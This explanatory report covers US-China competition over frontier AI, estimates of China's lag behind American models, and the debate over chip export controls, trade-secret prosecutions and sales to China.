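# US-China competition over frontier AI and the use of intellectual-property enforcement as a national security tool

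## What the two countries compete over and the tools the United States uses

The United States and China are the two leading developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and both governments regard it as a source of economic and military strength. American companies have so far built the most capable systems. The US government tries to preserve that lead by limiting what Chinese companies can buy, prosecuting people who take American firms' confidential technology, and penalising foreign organisations it considers a threat. Companies once used intellectual-property law mostly against one another, but the government now also uses it to protect the American lead.

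The United States and China compete mainly over frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long computer tasks, and some can find and exploit flaws in other people's systems. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the commission that advises Congress on economic and security relations with China, describes a contest that will "shape the global balance of power for decades".

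The two governments may want somewhat different things from frontier AI. Kyle Chan, a specialist in Chinese industrial policy, told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want a general-purpose technology for factories, hospitals, laboratories and government offices, rather than artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work. China's military and security agencies want the technology too. If Chan is right, trailing the best American model by some months hurts China less than it would in a race to artificial general intelligence.

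### What a frontier model is made from

A model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a computer uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Developers start with random values and have the model repeatedly predict the next piece of text across trillions of words, while software slightly adjusts the numbers after each error. They then train the model on worked examples and graded attempts so that it can answer questions and complete tasks.

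Compute, the computing power used to train or run a model, comes from specialised chips that companies install by the tens of thousands. Customs officers can in principle stop chips that are shipped across a border. But a Chinese company can also use chips through remote access, which means renting them while they stay in a data centre in a third country.

More compute generally makes a better model, but the relation is loose. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs and results of AI development, estimates that the American company xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. It estimates that the Beijing company Moonshot AI used about 4 × 10²⁴, less than a hundredth as many, to train Kimi K2 Thinking, released four months later. Yet the two models scored 147 and 145 on Epoch AI's index of capability. Epoch AI labels the Grok figure speculative,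 but the gap in compute would be wide even if that figure were far off. A central dispute between supporters and critics of American policy is how Kimi K2 Thinking came so close to Grok 4 with so much less compute.

Data is easier to move because it consists of files that can be sent over the internet. Much of it is text from the public web, which anyone can collect. Companies pay for or generate the scarcer data, such as experts' solutions to hard problems and automatically graded programming tasks.

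Methods are the knowledge of how to arrange the network, mix the data, and keep thousands of chips working at once, and of which promising ideas failed. Laboratories publish some of this knowledge in papers that anyone may lawfully read. They hold the rest as trade secrets, meaning information that is valuable because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A secret method can leave a laboratory in a copied document or in the memory of a researcher who changes jobs. The legal line is hard to draw in the second case, because employees may generally take their skill and experience to a new employer but not the old employer's secrets.

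A competitor can also exploit a finished model, either by copying its parameters or by training on its outputs. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the blog post *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). At one byte per parameter, that is 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive. Anyone who copies such a file gets the product of all the compute, data and work behind it. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. Most leading American developers keep their parameters private and sell access over the internet, so customers see only the outputs. But a competitor can collect those outputs and train its own model on them, a technique known as distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science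 adviser, accused Moonshot of doing this to Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models.

### How large the lead is

The lead is the time by which the best American models are ahead of the best Chinese ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, by the machine-learning researcher and author Sebastian Raschka (2026), gives the most recent estimate. It reports that on 3 December 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score among publicly available models, 368, on an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337, a level that an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached 93 days before. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind, so China is ahead by about three months among models that anyone can download.

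Raschka also gives a lag of 64 days for the same Kimi model, counted on 4 November, when Moonshot published the weights. Both numbers are correct, because the lag is shortest on the day a Chinese model appears and grows daily until a better Chinese model replaces it. The date of an estimate alone can therefore change the result by months.

Raschka compares open models with closed ones, which is only roughly a comparison of China with the United States. Chinese companies also keep some models closed. Alibaba, for example, offered Qwen3-Max only as an online service. The best Chinese model may therefore be closer to the frontier than the best open one. However, American laboratories may have reached a given score earlier with models they had not released. Anthropic employees Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) recount in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that the company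 announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations.

Using data through December 2025, Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States, and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. For 2026, Epoch AI puts the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, an average of four months behind the best closed ones.

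Estimates of this kind rest on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A single benchmark has a short useful life. Early models fail nearly all of it, later ones pass nearly all of it, and at either end it cannot tell a good model from a better one. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* deals with this by judging each period on the benchmarks that mattered at the time. An index instead puts many benchmarks on one scale. The statistical method behind the US government's version, item response theory, gives each model an ability *a* and each task a difficulty *d*. In its simplest form, on the government's scale, the odds that the model solves the task are

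odds = 10^((a − d)/400)

A model with an even chance of solving a task would solve it ten times for every failure if it gained 400 points. The lag is the number of months between the release of a Chinese model and the release of the first American model with the same ability.

Errors in the scores lead to sizable errors in the estimated gap in months. Epoch AI gives Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, a score of 145.3, a level that OpenAI's o3 had passed five months earlier. But the confidence interval runs from 139.8 to 153.2. A score at the low end would put Qwen3-Max at a level that OpenAI's smaller o3-mini had already passed in January, while a score at the high end would put it ahead of GPT-5, then OpenAI's best model.

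The US government runs its own evaluations of Chinese models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. The newest Chinese model on NIST's list of CAISI publications is GLM-5.3, which the Beijing company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, released in August 2026. That evaluation covers only cyber capabilities, meaning skill at attacking and defending computer systems. According to Fasano and colleagues, whose employer competes with Z.ai, CAISI rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. CAISI's latest evaluation of general ability is its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July. It rates GLM-5.2, released in June, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, a lag of six months. In April, CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, from another leading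 Chinese laboratory, was about eight months behind.

Much of the difference between CAISI's figures and the shorter ones comes from the choice of tests. On a public set of competition mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% in CAISI's runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On a well-known public test of fixing software bugs, they scored 75% and 81%. CAISI also wrote a private test, PortBench, in which the model has to rewrite a command-line program in a different programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 42% on it and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Z.ai had placed its model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

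The pattern extends beyond one model. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Public questions can leak into training data and developers can tune models for known tests, which would explain the difference. However, private tests may also be harder or measure less familiar work.

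How Chinese models compare with American ones also depends on the skill being tested. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten the best American models at designing web pages and other user-facing software, in a ranking by the evaluator Arena. scaling01 counted 12 wins over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose to publish. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American institutes, found the same model significantly below the newest frontier models. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, estimates that open-weight models lag by four to seven months in cyber skills, down from six to ten in its earlier measurements.

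Some widely repeated figures give the gap as a percentage rather than a length of time. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026) reported that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index declared the gap "effectively closed", with the top American model ahead by 2.7% in March. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, gave a gap of about 3%. A small percentage can correspond to several months. The average gap that Epoch AI measured in 2026 was eight points, about 5% of a leading model's score, and it took four months to cross. The percentage also depends on where the scale sets its zero.

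Estimates of the gap may also reflect the interests of whoever makes them. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* disputed CAISI's claim in April that the gap was widening, said the office probably had a political agenda, and pointed to independent measures on which the gap had stayed about the same. The suspicion has some basis. CAISI now has a new name, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists among its duties work to "ensure U.S. dominance" of international standards. In an August letter, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) complained that it had stopped publishing its results on content manipulation by Chinese models. Still, CAISI's estimate of China's lag fell from eight months to six between April and July, a change that an office intent on showing American superiority would be unlikely to publish. Mozilla's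 *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), from an organisation that campaigns for open software, estimates the lag at 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can finish.

Estimates from 2026 range from about two to eight months. Three to six months, the range Khanna uses, is a reasonable working figure for publicly available models. There is no good estimate for models the laboratories have not released.

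### The American tools

Washington has some means of acting on nearly every route by which these inputs travel, published papers being the main exception.

Federal prosecutors can charge a person or company with theft of trade secrets or with economic espionage. Theft of trade secrets requires no link to a foreign state, and an individual faces up to ten years in prison. Economic espionage requires intent or knowledge that the theft will benefit a foreign government, instrumentality or agent, and an individual faces up to fifteen years. The United States has no extradition treaty with China, so a suspect who has left for China usually avoids trial.

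**Civil suits.** A company can sue a former employee or a competitor over stolen trade secrets under state law or, since 2016, under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act. It can win damages and a court order against further use of the secret. The company alone decides whether to sue, and some choose to keep quiet rather than go through a public trial.

**Export licences.** The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires a licence to send listed goods, software or technical information to certain countries. The best-known controls cover advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The rules also cover some foreign products made with American technology, and they treat disclosing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States as an export.

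Suppliers need a licence from BIS to send controlled goods to foreign organisations on the **Entity List**, and BIS often refuses. BIS added Zhipu AI, now Z.ai, to the list in January 2025. The company has since released GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 and sold shares in Hong Kong, and by July 2026 investors valued it at $65 billion, according to CAISI.

**Sanctions.** The Treasury Department can freeze a foreign person's assets in the United States and forbid Americans to do business with them. In practice, this also cuts that person off from most banks elsewhere. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) provides for sanctions on foreign persons involved in significant trade-secret theft.

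**Visa and research-security rules.** Consular officers can refuse visas to students and researchers, and a 2020 presidential proclamation bars many Chinese graduate students with ties to institutions that support China's military. Research funding agencies require applicants to disclose foreign funding and positions, and can withhold grants from those who do not.

| Tool | Who uses it | Whom it can reach | What they have to show |
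|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal law | Justice Department | Defendants whom the United States can arrest, extradite or summon | Guilt beyond reasonable doubt |
| Civil suit | Owner of the secret | Anyone within a US court's jurisdiction | That the claim is more likely true than not |
| Export licence | BIS | Sellers of American and some foreign-made goods, worldwide | No wrongdoing by the buyer; the item, destination or use is enough |
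| Entity List | Committee of several departments, with Commerce in the chair | Foreign organisations, through their suppliers | Reasonable cause, from specific facts, to see a risk to US security or foreign policy |
| Sanctions | President, Treasury and State Departments | Foreign people and firms, through banks and trading partners | An official finding, which courts review with deference |
| Visa and research rules | State Department; funding agencies | Foreign students and researchers; applicants for federal grants | For a visa, an officer's judgement; for a grant, a breach of the rules |

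The tools that reach further require less proof. Prosecutors must present evidence to a jury to convict an engineer in California, but officials can restrict a laboratory in Beijing on reasonable suspicion, without a trial and partly on secret evidence.

### How intellectual property became a security matter

Congress created the two federal crimes in the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. Until then, trade secret cases had mostly been handled in state courts and through private suits, and federal prosecutors had to stretch older laws on fraud and stolen property to cover them. After the Cold War, FBI director Louis Freeh warned Congress that foreign intelligence services were turning to commercial secrets. In 1996 Americans suspected allies such as France as well as China, but over the next two decades the concern narrowed to China. In 2014 the Justice Department indicted five Chinese army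 officers for hacking American companies, and the following year Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking for commercial gain. Donald Trump's first administration combined commercial complaints about China with the security concerns. In August 2017 the US Trade Representative opened an investigation of China under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs in response to unfair foreign practices. In its March 2018 report, the office accused China of pressing foreign companies to hand over technology in return for market access, imposing unfair licensing terms, steering purchases of American technology firms, and breaking into company networks. The first tariffs followed in July, on $34 billion of Chinese goods a year. In August Congress passed a new export-control law that required the executive branch to identify "emerging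 and foundational technologies" essential to national security. The Commerce Department's list of candidates, published that November, included artificial intelligence.

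## The case for restricting technology and prosecuting theft

The Commerce Department's 2018 list put artificial intelligence alongside robotics, biotechnology and about a dozen other fields. Supporters of the measures now in force think AI matters far more than the others. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Frontier AI will decide which countries have the most military and economic power.
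2. China's government would use that power against other countries and against its own people.
3. Advanced AI needs very large numbers of chips, and the United States can withhold them.
4. A follower who copies methods or models avoids most of the cost of discovering them.
5. Each generation of AI helps to build the next, so a lead of a few months can grow into a lasting one.

Therefore the United States should withhold chips and punish theft, even at some cost to trade and scientific exchange.

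Dario Amodei makes the fullest version of this case in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) and later essays. He is the chief executive of Anthropic, which competes with Chinese laboratories and stands to gain if they run short of chips. The main advocate in Congress is the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), a bipartisan committee chaired by John Moolenaar, a Republican.

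### Power and the Chinese state

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a country's output now depends heavily on how many skilled people it has. If AI agents can do skilled work, a country can get more of it by adding chips, and its strength comes to depend on how good its models are and how many chips it has to run them. The paper also suggests that AI could locate an enemy's missile submarines or wreck its infrastructure in a sudden cyberattack. Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang had financial interests in the field. Schmidt, a former head of Google, invests in AI and defence companies, and Wang was then running a company that sold training data to American laboratories.

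Amodei argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that nuclear weapons may not be enough to protect a large power from very capable AI, which might track its submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. He thinks the stakes are too high to assume these methods would fail, though he does not claim they would work. Other defences, such as drones that shoot down drones, would need comparably powerful AI, so they also depend on who has the best models. He also considers parity with China insufficient. He wrote in 2025 that, even with equal models, China could direct more talent and capital to military uses and build on its large industrial base.

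Amodei begins his case against the CCP by noting that the Chinese government already runs a high-tech surveillance state and has used AI in its repression of the Uyghurs. But it still needs police officers and soldiers, who sometimes balk at orders. AI that could read every message and fly drones would remove that limit. He says democratic governments and AI companies could abuse the same tools, though he ranks them as lesser dangers.

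### Chips, copying and time

A model's performance depends on how much compute goes into it and how efficiently the developer uses that compute. In simplified form,

effective compute = C × m

where C is the compute and m is the efficiency of the developer's methods. Amodei illustrates this with made-up figures. Suppose a model that costs $10 million to train solves 40% of a set of coding tasks, and one that costs $100 million solves 60%. A method that doubles m cuts those prices to $5 million and $50 million. Developers do not keep the savings, he argues, but spend the same money on a better model. If both countries learn the method, m cancels out and the country with more chips stays ahead.

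Amodei was responding to people who thought DeepSeek had shown the chip controls to be pointless. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to American ones on some tasks and seemed to have cost far less. Amodei estimated that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, so someone was bound to produce a cheaper model around then, though it was a surprise that the company was Chinese.

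Hendrycks and his co-authors think governments can control chips much as they control enriched uranium, because chips are physical objects that very few companies can make. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that China was several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity, and that the critical period for AI would probably fall within those years. Much of the case depends on this timing. If the decisive systems are fifteen years away, China may have its own advanced chip industry by then, and the controls may have sped up its development.

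Copying is valuable because research is expensive. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, told the Select Committee that experiments use most of the compute at many frontier developers (*China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, 2026). Someone who steals the resulting method avoids running the experiments, including the ones that failed. Stealing a model's parameters also saves the cost of training, and distillation saves part of that cost.

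Mahmood also sees a sign of copying in the steadiness of China's lag, on the grounds that independent innovation would be unlikely to keep Chinese models the same few months behind. This is weak evidence, because Amodei's figures produce a steady lag without any copying. Suppose Chinese laboratories know the same methods but have only 1/k of the chips, and that effective compute at the frontier grows by a factor of g each year. They then reach each level late by

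lag in years = log k / log g

In January 2025 Amodei guessed that the major American companies had two to three times as many chips as DeepSeek. If efficiency gains alone make compute four times as effective each year (g = 4), that gives a lag of about six to ten months. Epoch AI measured an average lag of seven months. Growth in the number of chips would shorten the predicted lag. The formula does badly on Kimi K2 Thinking. Moonshot had a hundredth of xAI's training compute, which should have put it more than three years behind, but it was only four months behind. Moonshot either used its chips far better or had help.

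Finally, if AI does a growing share of the work of designing better AI, the leading country's AI improves faster than its rival's, and Amodei thinks this could make a temporary lead last. Some supporters add that a lead gives more time for safety work.

### Justice, deterrence and delay

Supporters of these measures often conflate three goals. They want to get justice for the company that lost its secret, deter others from stealing, and slow Chinese developers' progress.

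| Tool | Justice for the owner | Deterrence | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal prosecution | Punishment, sometimes restitution | Strong for people in the United States, weak for people in China | Little, once the secret has left |
| Civil suit | Damages and an order to stop using the secret | Some, if the user has assets within reach | Only if the court can bind the user |
| Chip controls | None | Penalties deter smugglers, not thieves | The main purpose |
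| Entity List | None | Some, if a listing follows misconduct | Some, through lost suppliers |
| PAIPA sanctions | No compensation | The main purpose | Some, through lost banks and customers |
| Visa and research rules | None | Little | Some, by limiting who learns a method |

A measure can achieve one of these aims and fail at another. Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, took files in 2022 and 2023, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. The verdict gave Google justice and may deter other engineers, but it came too late to prevent any use of the files before then. The 2014 indictment of the Chinese army officers led to no trial or compensation, yet it may have helped bring about the agreement between Obama and Xi. A civil settlement can fully satisfy the owner and still leave a Chinese competitor using the method.

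Chip controls delay companies whether or not they have stolen anything. Amodei says he does not see DeepSeek's researchers as adversaries and describes them as curious people who want to make useful technology. He would still deny them chips because they answer to the Chinese government.

Deterrence depends roughly on the size of the penalty times the chance of receiving it. Both can be high for an engineer in California, but the chance of a trial is close to zero for an executive in Beijing, however long the sentence. *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, therefore recommends penalties that don't require an arrest, namely putting companies that copy American models on the Entity List and sanctioning them under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act.

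### How the tools depend on one another

A laboratory that wants more effective compute can buy chips or improve its methods, and will normally do whichever is cheaper. Chip controls make buying chips expensive or illegal for a Chinese laboratory. A stolen method that doubles its effective compute is then worth as much to it as a second stock of chips, which it cannot lawfully buy. Mahmood likewise says that China's shortages of chips, capital and talent push it towards illegitimate means.

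Tighter chip controls should lead to more attempted theft. Supporters conclude that the controls need to be combined with enforcement against theft, but critics can count the extra theft as a harm caused by the controls.

Copying depends on chips too. A laboratory needs compute to turn millions of copied outputs into a model, and IAPS points out that renting chips abroad also frees the laboratory's chips at home. IAPS wants the Commerce Department to weigh this risk when it decides on chip exports. Stolen parameters are also less useful without chips, because a thief can copy the file in hours but needs hardware to run large numbers of AI agents.

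In February 2023, the Justice and Commerce Departments created the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, which brings together prosecutors, federal agents and export-control investigators to keep advanced technology from China, Russia and other hostile states. The same team can pursue both an engineer who steals trade secrets and a broker who smuggles chips.

Moolenaar also treats chip sales and espionage as one problem. On 1 December 2026, members of two House committees questioned Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, the leading AI chip designer. Moolenaar said in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Jensen Huang Has Been Very Naive About the Challenge We Face* (2026) that he found it hard to believe Huang was unaware of the threat of Chinese espionage, and called this a security blind spot.

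### Where supporters disagree

Amodei wants no sales of chips, chipmaking tools or data centres to the CCP. Moolenaar is close to this position. "Our most advanced AI chips are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy," he said in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). He was welcoming a November rule that, according to BIS (2026), should stop Chinese users from getting around the chip controls through remote access. Data centres now need a licence for advanced chips if they supply significant compute to companies with a Chinese parent, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Moolenaar wants Congress to go further and put export controls into the year-end defence bill, as he said in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar Statement on Jensen Huang's Resignation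 from NVIDIA* (2026).

Others would block only the best chips. In early 2026 the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a powerful chip but not its most advanced, according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). Nvidia itself stopped those shipments in November, during the eleven days between Huang's resignation and his reinstatement. Secretary of State Marco Rubio has emphasized chipmaking equipment, which determines how soon China can make its own chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks the controls on Nvidia's exports now go far enough, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). That report appeared days after BIS issued the remote-access rule, which the Treasury Department had helped to write.

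A deeper disagreement concerns whom the controls are meant to stop. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues for keeping chips and model parameters mainly from terrorists and small pariah states, though people often cite it in support of keeping them from China. Hendrycks and colleagues would encourage China to guard its own chips, much as the United States wanted Russia to guard its uranium. They expect China to sabotage any American project that threatens to dominate it, so they regard a very large lead as dangerous. They also think American companies cannot realistically keep secrets from a superpower.

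The two sides also disagree about Chinese researchers. Mahmood notes that about 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions earned their first degree in China, and warns that Chinese law obliges citizens to help the intelligence services. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that removing Chinese researchers would send talent abroad and weaken the United States. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, agrees with Amodei about export controls but thinks Amodei's aggressively adversarial framing makes good outcomes less likely.

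### Claims that evidence could settle

The case depends on factual claims that could turn out to be wrong:

1. The United States can keep China from getting advanced chips by the million. Amodei thought smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. At around 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including its share of servers and cooling, that is about a million chips. They would cost some $20 billion at the price Amodei implied for DeepSeek's. If the estimate is right, and most of the chips arrived after the United States restricted them, enforcement up to now has failed his test.

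2. A shortage of compute holds Chinese laboratories back. In January 2025 Amodei expected the gap in chips to grow, and thought that only for a short time would several companies be able to build good reasoning models. China's lag should therefore have widened. Most estimates for 2026 show it steady or shrinking. Supporters can blame smuggling, remote access and distillation, in which case the lag should widen if the November rule works.

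3. Copying explains much of China's progress. If so, Chinese models should fall further behind when American companies shut down the accounts that collect their outputs, and laboratories that never copied should do clearly worse than those that did.

4. Punishment reduces theft. The number of convictions cannot show this, because it also rises when investigators work harder. A better measure is how often American laboratories detect attempted theft, adjusted for how hard they look, before and after major convictions and sanctions.

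5. Better models would let the Chinese state do harmful things that it cannot do with the models it has. Military and police purchasing records should then show demand for the newest systems, and not just for cheap ones that are good enough.

6. A lead of months turns into lasting power. American forces or companies would have to do important things with the newest models that their Chinese counterparts could not do with models three to six months older. The lead should also lengthen as AI takes over more of the research.

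## The case that restrictions and prosecutions backfire

Critics make two independent arguments, which people often confuse, that these measures hurt the country that imposes them. The commercial argument is that the United States gains more by selling chips and models to Chinese companies than by refusing. The other is that American AI depends on immigrants and open research, so treating researchers of Chinese origin as suspects wrongs them and drives away some of the people who produce the American lead.

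### The commercial case for selling

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, is the best-known advocate of selling AI chips to China. He has estimated the Chinese AI market at $50 billion, so his company stands to gain a great deal from those sales.

The argument starts with CUDA, the software platform through which programmers use Nvidia's chips. Nvidia released it in 2007, and it runs only on Nvidia's hardware. To move to the Ascend chips of Huawei, China's leading chip designer, a Chinese laboratory has to rewrite and retest much of its code and deal with the kinds of faults that Nvidia's customers found and fixed years ago. Few laboratories will do this while they can still buy from Nvidia. If Washington stops the sales, they have to, and once they have switched, they have little reason to come back. Huawei also gets their money and their engineers' help in debugging its software.

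Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said on CNBC in July 2025 that the aim was to sell China enough that its "developers get addicted to the American technology stack". David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, argued that month that refusing to sell even Nvidia's weaker chips would give Huawei the whole Chinese market and the scale to compete abroad.

The same reasoning applies to models. A developer who cannot get or afford an American model can download a Chinese one and build products around it. *Jensen Huang's five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia's next steps* (Ahmed, 2026) interprets Huang's December statement to the House as a plan to secure the future of open-weight AI and keep CUDA relevant. Nvidia can profit from any open-weight model that people run on its chips, whoever trained it.

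### Did the controls create Huawei's market?

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said in May 2025 that "all in all, the export control was a failure." BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO praises Trump move to scrap some AI export curbs* (2025) reports that he was attacking the Biden administration's diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three tiers of access to American chips and shut China out entirely. His evidence, though, came from China, where Nvidia's market share had fallen from 95% to 50% since Joe Biden took office, according to Dyos (2025) in *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips*. Huang said that Chinese companies would turn to the "second best" option if they could not buy from Nvidia, DW reported.

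The fall in market share is weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose Chinese companies buy N chips from Nvidia and H from Chinese makers. Nvidia's share is

share = N / (N + H)

With N = 95 and H = 5, the share is 95%. If controls cut N to 5 and Chinese makers produce no extra chips, the share falls to 50% and China has lost 90% of its supply. A supporter of the controls would call that a success. Huang's argument depends on H having grown because of the controls, and only figures for Huawei's output can show whether it did.

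Supporters of export controls also reply that China wanted its own chips long before the United States restricted sales. Beijing published a national plan for the industry in June 2014 and set up a state investment fund of about $22 billion that autumn. The Made in China 2025 programme followed in 2015. Huawei announced its first Ascend chips in 2018, four years before Washington imposed broad controls on AI chips. Supporters argue that China would have replaced Nvidia as soon as it could, and that sales would only have helped its laboratories in the meantime.

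This reply shows what the Chinese government wanted, but Chinese companies did not necessarily want the same thing. By Huang's figures, Nvidia still had 95% of the market more than six years after the 2014 plan, because companies preferred the better product. The controls gave those companies a commercial reason to do what their government had been asking. So the 2014 plan does not refute Huang, although it means China probably would not have stayed dependent for good.

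A better reply is that a protected market helps Huawei only if it can make more chips. If it already sells every Ascend chip its factories can produce, extra customers add little for now. Supporters therefore want to restrict chipmaking machines as well. In *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire (2026) says Congress will probably pass the MATCH Act by the end of the year. The bill would ban the Dutch company ASML from selling China its immersion lithography machines, which print fine circuits on silicon. Critics can make the same argument about this ban, that it will create a protected market for Chinese toolmakers.

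Chinese state media agree with Huang on this point. In Global Times' *Washington uses Nvidia's Huang as political leverage to expand tech restrictions* (2026), Chinese experts warn that tougher curbs would speed up China's development of domestic alternatives and hurt American companies. Beijing may well oppose the controls because it expects them to hurt China now, even though it also expects them to help companies like Huawei later.

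### Leverage, research money and standards

China's dependence on American chips is supposed to let Washington threaten to stop sales, but buyers who expect that threat will prepare for it. The United States cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in 2018 and Huawei soon afterwards, so Chinese companies have good reason to keep a second supplier even when they can buy from Nvidia. The threat also applies only to future purchases, because Washington cannot take back chips already delivered, which companies go on using to train models for years.

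Chinese sales do help pay for American research, but the effect is probably small. In the financial year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia spent about $12.9 billion on research and development, roughly a tenth of its revenue. At that proportion, capturing the whole $50 billion Chinese market would add about $5 billion a year to its research budget. But Nvidia also spent $33.7 billion that year buying back its own shares, so a lack of cash was not limiting its research. Supporters of the restrictions add that when chips are scarce, each one sold to China is one an American company cannot buy.

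Huang's favourite comparison on standards is with mobile networks. "We cannot make the same mistake we made with 5G," he told House members on 1 December, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Huawei became the largest maker of 5G equipment, while the United States had no large maker of its own. The comparison only partly fits, because American equipment makers such as Lucent and Motorola had merged with foreign rivals or sold their network businesses years before, for reasons unrelated to export controls. Both sides can cite Huawei's later history. Its revenue fell by more than a quarter in 2021, after Washington cut it off from foreign chipmakers and it sold its Honor phone brand, but two years later it was selling a phone with an advanced processor made in China.

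The argument about standards is much stronger for sales to third countries. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which Sacks helped to write, called failing to meet foreign demand for American AI an "unforced error" that would send buyers to rivals. Many people who oppose all sales to China would happily sell to India. However, chips are also diverted through third countries. McGuire reports that the November rule requires a licence for exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. This requirement makes diversion harder, but it also gives honest buyers a reason to consider Huawei.

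### What changed in 2026

The commercial case was partly tested in 2026, when the administration licensed sales of the H200 and China bought very few. EconoTimes reports that H200 shipments to China-based customers brought in less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter ending in July, and that Chinese restrictions kept the company from selling all the chips its licences covered. "They're rejecting our chips," Sacks had told Bloomberg in December 2025, attributing this to China's wish for semiconductor independence. By June, ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) described Huawei as overtaking Nvidia in China.

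Huang can argue that he warned of this and that Washington eased its restrictions too late. But by 2026 a change in American policy could no longer restore China's dependence by itself, because the Chinese government was also limiting purchases. Huawei is also targeting the advantage the argument relies on. Its supervisory board chairman, Guo Ping, told new employees in September that the company's goal in computing was to become Nvidia, and that rapid change in AI might weaken protections such as CUDA (Zhou, 2026, *Huawei's Big Bets on Becoming Nvidia*).

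Huang, the argument's main advocate, also lost standing. Nvidia announced on 12 November that he had resigned and that Colette Kress, the finance chief, would run the company for the time being. The board reinstated him on 23 November. Nvidia said that independent directors were still investigating reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted him, but that input from senior US officials had left the board confident his return posed no security risk. Congress is examining whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips, passed them to China. EconoTimes notes that nobody has established that it did, and Huang says he did not believe it was. But according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* (2026), he had professed certainty for years that chips were not reaching China. He has now told senators that he probably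 learned of possible smuggling around 2025.

Jensen Huang's written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), is more cautious than his 2025 remarks. He still wants the world to build its AI infrastructure on American technology. But he also says America should get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country, a position that supporters of restrictions could accept. He concedes that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently" Nvidia's place in geopolitics.

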